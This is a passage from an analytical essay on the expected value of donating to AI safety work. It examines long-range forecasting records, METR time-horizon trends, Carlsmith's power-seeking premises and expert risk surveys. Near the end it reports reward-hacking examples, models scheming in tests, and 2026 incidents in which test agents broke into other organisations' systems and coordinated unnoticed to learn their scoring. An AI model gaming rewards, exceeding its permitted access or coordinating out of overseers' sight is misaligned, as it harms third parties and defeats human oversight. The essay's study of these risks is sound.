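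The decision relied heavily on judgement. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that the project deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, with helping to persuade him. It also reports a grant for a new research centre built around the interests of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. On the GiveWell blog in 2014, Karnofsky said that he first saw some effective altruists' views on global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found that they had done more research than he had thought.

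Heuristics therefore don't have to count against AI safety work. In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors against the Institute because he distrusted long calculations and unproven organisations. Four years later he still distrusted such calculations, but he had more experts to consult and more places to send money. One funder's change of mind is only weak evidence that the work is worthwhile, especially since it depended on so many personal judgements.

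### Where heuristics get their record

People have reason to trust a heuristic that has worked before. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics in the Real World* traces such rules to evolution and to individual and collective learning. Fielders can learn from many missed catches, and investors can compare the 1/N rule with decades of returns. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why rules that work on this scale should also work for the long-term future. It addresses this question to both Karnofsky and *Heuristics for clueless agents*. Karnofsky observed that following common-sense morality often leads to unexpected good outcomes, but he could observe only fairly near-term outcomes.

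Yudkowsky made a similar point about testing AI in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). If a thousand draws from an unchanging barrel all turn out well, he would trust the next draw. But 10,000 trials in a simulation don't tell us what a system will do in the real world, because the context has changed. A donor who dismisses dramatic predictions because most of them have been wrong also assumes that the context will stay the same, and machines more capable than people might change it.

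The lack of feedback counts against the calculation as well, since nobody has tested an estimate of *r* for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It is less of a problem for rules about organisations. The Institute was a small non-profit, and donors have experience with thousands of those, so they had good reason to worry about its financial controls whatever they thought of AI. The lack of feedback is most serious for rules about the danger. The rule that humanity will survive the century has been right every time anyone could check it, but nobody would be alive to observe a failure.

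## How well have extrapolations about AI progress held up?

Forecasts of what machines will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of human survival, because many of them name a date and some of those dates have passed. They are mainly relevant to *p*, since machines have to become very capable before they can cause the kind of catastrophe the Institute feared. How much a donor should trust them depends partly on how accurate forecasts over ten years or more have been in other fields.

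### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Luke Muehlhauser looked for this record after leaving the Institute for Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned little from it. People cite the old predictions that support their own view of whether long-range forecasting works, and many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a computer that can only pass IQ tests would count.

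Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they claimed 90 percent confidence, but not if they claimed 50 percent. A good score may also only mean that the questions were easy, unless it is compared with the score of a simple method such as extending the existing trend.

Muehlhauser thought the best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose slow-moving questions, such as which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

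In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
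|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A government needs technology, money and a motive to build a bomb, so a specialist can check for each of them. Borders change for too many local reasons to check in this way. Predicting AI progress may be more like predicting who will build a bomb, since progress depends heavily on computing power and data, which people can count. Predicting whether people will keep control of the machines seems more like predicting border changes.

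The nuclear result rests on only three countries that got the bomb: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists gave Iran an average 52 percent chance of getting it, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody knows how close Iran came. If Iran had got the bomb and prompted its neighbours to do the same, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared.

The score also depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a forecaster who divided all of them by ten would score the same. The order is enough for deciding which country to watch, but a donor who multiplies *p* by *r* and *V* needs *p* itself to be about right.

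*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested simple statistical models on long annual records from many countries. For variables that tend to return to an average, two of the models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. A model can be well calibrated by giving wide ranges, and forecasters need the long record to work out how wide those ranges should be.

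### How fast does accuracy fall?

David Rhys Bernard, an economist at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured how forecasts become less accurate as the time horizon lengthens. He used eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming, some of which had followed people for many years. For each trial, he predicted the later effects from the earlier ones and compared the predictions with what happened.

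Long-range questions are sometimes easier than short-range ones, which can hide the loss of accuracy over longer horizons. To address this, Bernard predicted the same result from different distances in time. For example, he could predict the ten-year effect of deworming from two years of data, and then again from six. The variance of the errors grew gradually and roughly linearly over horizons of 1 to 20 years.

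He then applied the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky, shrinking each forecast towards a prior of zero as its error grows. The summary of his post says that a forecast keeps a tenth of its value after 561 years and a hundredth after 6,168. The main text gives 1,600 and 18,000 years instead. Both pairs fit the same formula,

**weight after t years = 1 / (1 + t/T)**

where *T* is about 60 years for the first pair and about 180 for the second. After *T* years, a forecast counts for half.

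In Bostrom's Earth-bound future, a billion people at a time live for another billion years. If we weight each year by the formula and add them up, those billion years count as about 1,000 years when *T* is 60, or 2,800 when it is 180. *V* falls from 10¹⁶ lives to 10 billion or 28 billion, compared with the 8 billion people alive now. With *p* at 10 percent and *r* at one in a million, the $1 million programme would save 1,000 to 2,800 expected lives. That is still more than the 200 from bed nets, but far fewer than the billion we get without the weighting.

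This calculation can't be taken literally, because it fits a line to 20 years of data and extends it over a billion years. When Bernard allowed the line to curve, he got a very wide range of answers. Extinction also differs from a cash grant, whose effects may fade or grow in ways that are hard to foresee. If humanity dies out this century, we can be sure that nobody will be alive in 500 years, though we can't be sure how many people would have been alive otherwise.

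Bernard also tested human forecasters, and describes the results in Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding request with a later progress report. Participants saw the early results of seven trials and predicted the effects after five to ten years. Experienced forecasters did better than academics when he scored the whole range they gave, but their central guesses were no better. Every group was overconfident. Bernard himself had been 75 percent sure that he could recruit 30 experienced forecasters if he got the money, but he recruited fewer.

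He and the economist Eva Vivalt have also written a chapter on forecasting the far future. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they argue that incomplete data and nonlinear change make it very hard to forecast decades or centuries ahead.

### Predictions from the Friendly AI debate

We can now check some of the predictions that the Institute's supporters made. Ben Garfinkel collected several of Yudkowsky's in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), where he argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. Garfinkel said that he had picked bad predictions and that a fuller list would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

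In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001, the year of *Creating Friendly AI*, he expected the Institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He called this only a guess and said it depended on funding. The Institute was also designing a programming language for this AI, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. The nanotechnology did not arrive, and the Institute did not build the AI.

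Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from before 2003. Garfinkel thinks the early predictions still matter because they resemble Yudkowsky's later predictions that a new technology will very probably kill everyone soon.

Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson is more informative, because Yudkowsky was older and the two disagreed about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself. He thought this would take little computing power, and that economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson expected computing power and "content", meaning data, to matter more. Neither foresaw today's methods, but Hanson was closer. Companies have built their leading models with enormous amounts of computing power and data, and the models have improved over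 many releases.

This counts against a sudden takeoff from a basement, and so against the most dramatic argument for a high *p*. It counts less against Muehlhauser's shorter argument, which didn't depend on one. It may also lower *r* for the Institute's early work, since theories about hand-written programs may not help much with systems that learn from data. Garfinkel's impression was that Yudkowsky's early technical work hadn't clearly been of much use in developing AI.

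The critics Kruel and Karnofsky made fewer predictions that can be checked, because they mostly questioned the reasoning and gave few dates. Karnofsky's 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser about tools and agents did have a clear outcome, since Muehlhauser expected someone to build agents and developers now sell agents that write and run software.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known trends in AI progress. Its researchers time skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve that predicts each model's success rate from how long a task takes people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

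Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a single number, the doubling time *D*, describes the trend:

**horizon after t days = horizon now × 2^(t/D)**

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time of AI models' time horizons since 2024 at 89 days. METR's January 2026 table gives about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings.

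| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Time to go from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |
| Since 2024, with METR's older task set | 109 days | 14 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2 years |

Extrapolating the trend since 2024 therefore puts month-long tasks in early 2027, while extrapolating the trend since 2019 puts them in early 2028. The longer series has more data, but the shorter one is better if whatever sped up progress in 2024 continues. Statistical tests on past models cannot settle whether it will.

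The first two rows cover the same period but use different tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Other choices change the level of the line more than its slope. According to METR's (2026) list of the measure's limitations, using the arithmetic mean of the professionals' times instead of the geometric mean would make the averages about 25 percent longer. If every horizon rose by that much, the projected date for the month-long task would move forward by a third of a doubling time, or 29 days at the faster rate. Choosing between the fastest and slowest trends moves that date by more than a year.

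In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, though it noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The leading model then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a horizon of about an hour. At seven months per doubling, the best model a year later should have reached about three hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12. Someone who extended the long trend would have been right to expect rapid growth, but their forecast would have been about four times too low.

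That test will be hard to repeat. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level in spring 2026. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires many tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly all the available tasks, its horizon lies beyond the longest ones and has to be extrapolated. Longer tasks would help, but a skilled person has to do each one first, so adding a month-long task requires a month of that person's work.

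A horizon also sounds more impressive than it is. METR warns that a model's 50 percent horizon doesn't mean we can hand over all shorter tasks to it, since some are worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 80 percent of 2.4-hour tasks. Its odds of success then rise from one to one to four to one. If the odds keep quadrupling with each fivefold cut in task length, they reach 49 to one, or 98 percent, only for tasks of about eight minutes.

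### Forecasters against results

Professional and serious amateur forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the results on 38 questions. Three of the questions were about how language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

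| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On each test, the specialists gave the result between two and three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The three results are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because the same advances in language models improved all three scores. If the results were independent, their combined probability would be 2.3 percent by the specialists' forecasts and 0.13 percent by the superforecasters', a ratio of about 17.

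The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports the opposite error. In a randomised trial in mid-2025, some participants could use language models for biology laboratory tasks and others had only the internet. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants without language models would succeed at three core tasks, and 7 percent did. For those with the models, the median forecast was 27 percent and the result was 5 percent.

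This time the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists, so skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting what people can do with the models. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be today.

These results make it hard to correct for past errors with a simple rule. Yudkowsky's early predictions were too soon, while the tournament's forecasts and METR's long trend were too slow. If a donor had moved every forecast earlier because benchmark scores rose faster than expected, they would have made the error in the laboratory worse.

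### From capability to catastrophe

Suppose that a trend predicts exactly when machines will be able to do a month's work. The donor then knows more about one step in the argument for *p*, and still has to estimate the others. To keep the sum short, take three steps: people build very capable machines this century, the machines pursue goals that conflict with ours, and people fail to stop them. If the donor gives these steps probabilities of 50, 20 and 10 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then

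**p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 percent**

If the donor concludes from METR's trend that the first step is 95 percent likely, *p* rises to 1.9 percent. Even if the first step were certain, *p* would be only 2 percent unless the other two probabilities changed. If only people alive now count, the $1 million programme needs a *p* of 2.5 percent to match bed nets, so this donor should still buy nets.

Rapid progress might also change the other two probabilities. Developers who have less time between models have less time to find mistakes, and more capable machines may be harder to stop, though they might also be better at finding flaws in other machines. A donor has to argue for each of these effects separately, using evidence about how systems behave and how well people control them, because none of them follows from the trend in task lengths.

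A good record on one question may still be a reason to trust someone on another, depending on how similar the questions are. Suppose a donor has two equally trusted advisers, one who puts *p* at 10 percent and one who puts it at 0.1 percent. The average of their estimates is about 5 percent. If the first adviser also did better at predicting the benchmarks by the full ratio of 17, and the donor applied that ratio to the question of catastrophe, the weighted average would rise to about 9.5 percent. If the donor thought that predicting test scores took a different skill from predicting catastrophe, the average would stay at about 5 percent.

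Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Test results can show which group better predicted test scores, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes or near misses for checking their forecasts of catastrophe.

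The evidence is even less relevant to *r*. Bernard distinguishes forecasts of what the world will be like from forecasts of the difference an action will make, and notes that most research on forecasting concerns the first kind. Estimating *r* requires a forecast of the second kind. METR's trend is of the first kind, so even if it perfectly predicted how capable models will be in 2028, we would still not know how much a given research programme would lower the risk.

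The trend does help with one part of *r*, whether the work will be ready in time. Suppose a programme needs 18 months to produce a method that makes models safer, and the method is useful only if developers have it before models can do month-long tasks. If the programme had started when Opus 4.6 came out, it would finish about six months early with horizons doubling every 196 days, and about seven months late with horizons doubling every 89 days.

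## What do estimates of an AI catastrophe rest on now?

In 2010 Kruel complained that no observation could seemingly count against the danger from AI, whereas anyone could check the danger from asteroids against past impacts. A trend of growing machine capabilities doesn't resolve his objection, since a very capable machine may be harmless. People have since tried to estimate *p* by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises, surveying AI researchers, and paying forecasters to argue with one another. In 2026, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers without permission, which gave both sides something to observe.

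### Multiplying the premises

Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known calculation, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while he worked at Open Philanthropy. His six premises all concern the danger, whereas Kruel's nine also covered the Institute, so the product of their probabilities is an estimate of *p*. The premises are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans using a fairly accurate model of what gaining power would achieve. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

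| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Raised by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.70 |
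| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **8.4%** |

Raising the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises by 0.05 raises their product by almost two-thirds, and lowering each by 0.05 reduces the product to 3 percent. Hardly anyone could defend choosing 0.40 over 0.45 for such a premise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got answers from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

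In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the factors could produce that rise. Adding 0.1 to each, with the last capped at 1, gives 12.7 percent.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought that even 10 percent would be far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he blamed Carlsmith's low estimate on the "multiple-stage fallacy", which Yudkowsky had also written about. In this fallacy, people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step of an argument a probability of around 50 percent. Six such steps multiply to 1.6 percent and three to 12.5 percent, whatever the argument is about.

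Multiplying is correct if each probability really does assume that the earlier premises are true. The trouble is that people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that three premises are each 90 percent likely if AI is hard to control and 10 percent likely if it is easy to control, and that we have no idea which it is. Each premise on its own is then 50 percent likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the right answer is

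**½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5 percent**

Someone who learns that one premise is true should suspect that AI is hard to control, and so raise their probability for the next premise from 50 to 82 percent. If they learn that premise is true too, they should raise their probability for the last one to 89 percent.

Carlsmith accepted that premises can share a cause, but replied that some arguments do need several separate things to go wrong. His example was the prediction that on New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought people should find the shared cause and make it a separate premise. He also saw little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon people build it.

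He had tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent. If the number of premises had determined his answer, halving that number should have raised the answer a good deal. This is a weak check, though, because he already knew the longer version's result, and he said he had got used to thinking in terms of its six premises.

Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and his quick guesses for the six premises came to 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy himself. But the drop was 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about AI. Replacing only Carlsmith's probability that people will be able to build such systems with Soares's raises the result from 4.6 to 6 percent. Replacing only the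 probability that the systems will go on to disempower us raises it to 22 percent.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that the usual calculation errs in the other direction. When people's estimates for each premise differ by orders of magnitude, a few very high ones can dominate the average. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was 1.6 percent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. That may be right, but a donor who maximises expected value needs the mean, as with Karnofsky's adjustment. If there is a nine in ten chance that the risk is 1 percent and a one in ten chance that it is 50 percent, the mean is 5.9 percent.

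### Asking AI researchers

Survey respondents can estimate the final probability directly, so the surveyor doesn't have to choose premises. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's fourth round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For the main question on catastrophe, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

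A year earlier, the median had been 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. In 2023 the share was already between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

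Respondents disagree far more than the averages suggest. Almost half put the chance below 10 percent, while 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

It is also unclear whose views the survey estimates represent. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and 10 percent replied. It analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future, which would raise the estimates. But AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to, and nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the estimates.

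A public event on AI risk at Harvard gives some idea of how much selection matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median of around 50 percent. Selection doesn't explain all of the difference, because the organisers also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

The wording of a question can greatly change researchers' forecasts. The 2024 respondents thought there would be an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. These sound like much the same event, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording affects researchers' answers about their own field this much, it probably affects their answers about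 extinction too.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. We can't infer *p* from this view about policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent might well want to slow down, while someone who puts it at 20 percent might think a slowdown would only hand the lead to a less careful developer.

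### Forecasters who argued for months

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. The table shows the participants' estimates.

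| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A donor's choice would depend on which group's estimates they used. If only people alive now count, the $1 million programme with an *r* of one in a million saves lives at the same cost as bed nets when *p* is 2.5 percent. With the median specialist's estimate, the programme saves a life for about $4,200, slightly less than the $5,000 for nets. With the median superforecaster's estimate, it costs about $33,000 per life, and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates at which nets would save a life for less.

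After months of argument failed to close the gap, the organisers ran a follow-up study to find out why the two sides disagreed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

New evidence might not bring superforecasters and specialists together. Suppose both groups agree that some discovery is eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The median superforecaster should then move from 0.38 percent to 3 percent, and the median specialist from 3 percent to 20 percent. When people start far apart and read the evidence in the same way, their estimates stay about as far apart in relative terms until the evidence becomes overwhelming. To close the gap sooner, they would have to resolve whatever made their starting points differ.

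More recent estimates are often around 10 percent, which makes experts seem to agree more than they do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave 10 percent.

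| Who | Probability | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, revised | over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| AI Impacts survey | 10% (median) | Extinction, or disempowerment about as bad | no date |
| Hinton | 10% | AI kills everyone | within a decade |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills everyone | within a decade |
| MIT panel | 10% | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | within five years, without more safeguards |

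An event could count as a catastrophe for the MIT panel and still do less damage than Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by a figure Carlsmith cites. Hinton and Hubinger were talking about the death of everyone on Earth, so a person could accept the panel's 10 percent and still think the chance of extinction is one in a million.

Other warnings don't include a probability. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who has worked for years on making AI safe, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He may be right, but a donor can't tell whether "meaningful" means 2 percent or 40 percent.

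### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. They describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to similar past cases. A physicist can work the figure out from a well-tested theory. A forecaster who can do neither can ask us to trust their judgement because they have been right before.

Astronomers have good grounds for estimating the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, even though they have never seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they know from physics how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. For AI, people suggest comparisons such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from either whether we will lose control of machines smarter than we are,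 and that we have no theory for calculating the probability.

That leaves judgement, and they argue that nobody can demonstrate good judgement about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If their questions ranged evenly from the nearly impossible to the nearly certain, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to determine reliably who was better using one common scoring rule. Someone whose estimates for rare disasters are thousands of times too high could therefore have an excellent record.

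This calculation overstates the problem because it mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose we look only at the cautious forecaster's 1 percent predictions, where the true chances range evenly from 0 to 1 percent. Out of 2,000 such predictions, about 20 events should happen if the forecaster is right, but only about 10 will. There would be only about one chance in a hundred of seeing so few if the forecaster were right, so 2,000 forecasts are enough to expose the error. The harder problem, which they illustrate with a forecaster who is good at predicting elections and then announces that aliens are about to land, is that a good record on rare floods or coups may be no evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

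They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar problem in his own case, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were worried about it. One scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the higher end of their range.

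Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about legitimacy. They think a state should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, so their conclusion doesn't apply to someone deciding where to give $500. But their reasons for doubting the forecasts do apply, because multiplying a guessed probability by 8 billion lives doesn't make the probability more reliable.

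The best short reply came from a reader of the essay, who said that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether we shouldn't also want policies that do good if the risk is high. Carlsmith similarly wrote that our actions often amount to bets about the future whether or not we write down a forecast, and by that reasoning a government that does nothing about AI is betting that the risk is low.

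Numbers also help people find out where they disagree, as Soares and Carlsmith did. They are less useful to other people deciding how worried to be. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

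Another reader raised an important problem for the formula *p* × *r* × *V*. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it. With AI, the same companies build the systems and try to make them controllable, so it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean. Someone who thinks the risk without safety work is 30 percent, but expects such work to remove two-thirds of it, might answer a survey with 10 percent. A donor who uses that answer for *p* has already subtracted the benefit they are trying to estimate. The MIT panel avoided part of this problem by asking what would happen without more safeguards.

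### Evidence for the early premises

A donor who distrusts all of these estimates can still ask whether events have made particular premises more or less likely. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument into smaller claims that researchers can check separately, such as the claim that a system can tell whether it is in training or in use.

His first two premises look much safer than they did in 2021. He gave a 20 percent chance to the possibility that people would have no strong reason to build systems that plan, because simpler ones might do most of the work. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so that doubt has largely gone. Today's systems may not yet outperform the best humans at enough of the tasks that bring power, but METR's trend makes it harder to believe that none will by 2070. If we treat both premises as certain and leave the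 others alone, the product is

**0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9 percent**

But the other probabilities may not stay the same. Carlsmith thought that 50 years gave people a long time to learn how to control such systems. If the systems arrive much sooner, people will have less time.

The next premise concerns how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways that training can go wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race. Second, a system may learn a habit that works in training but not in other situations. One system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone.

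These examples prove that the problem exists, but they fall well short of Carlsmith's premise, which requires systems whose faults are hard to fix and which people still want to use, either because the faults stay hidden or because the systems are too profitable to give up. The designers could easily see that the boat was going in circles. Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would reveal many of the faults unless the systems hid them. More recent models have shown signs of scheming in tests, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* found that safety training makes agents considerably less vulnerable.

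People also disagree about whether a system with faulty goals would seek power at all. The standard argument is that money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so most goals give a system a reason to acquire them. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of this mathematically, and Thorstad raises five challenges to their theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Bales and colleagues report a simpler objection from Goertzel, that the goals that matter are the ones AI systems will actually have. Developers and training data shape those goals, so they may be very different from a random sample of all possible goals. The same objection weakened Yudkowsky's claim that most possible minds are unfriendly. It also applies to sceptics who show that a randomly chosen goal would not lead to power-seeking.

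### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though the test was supposed to isolate them from one another. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency.

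People who worry about AI see this as a small example of the power-seeking argument. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR thought they did it mainly to find out how the test was scored, and that breaking into another company's computers was a means to that end. A system with a quite different goal might have had the same reason to break in. Hundreds of the agents also coordinated without their developers noticing.

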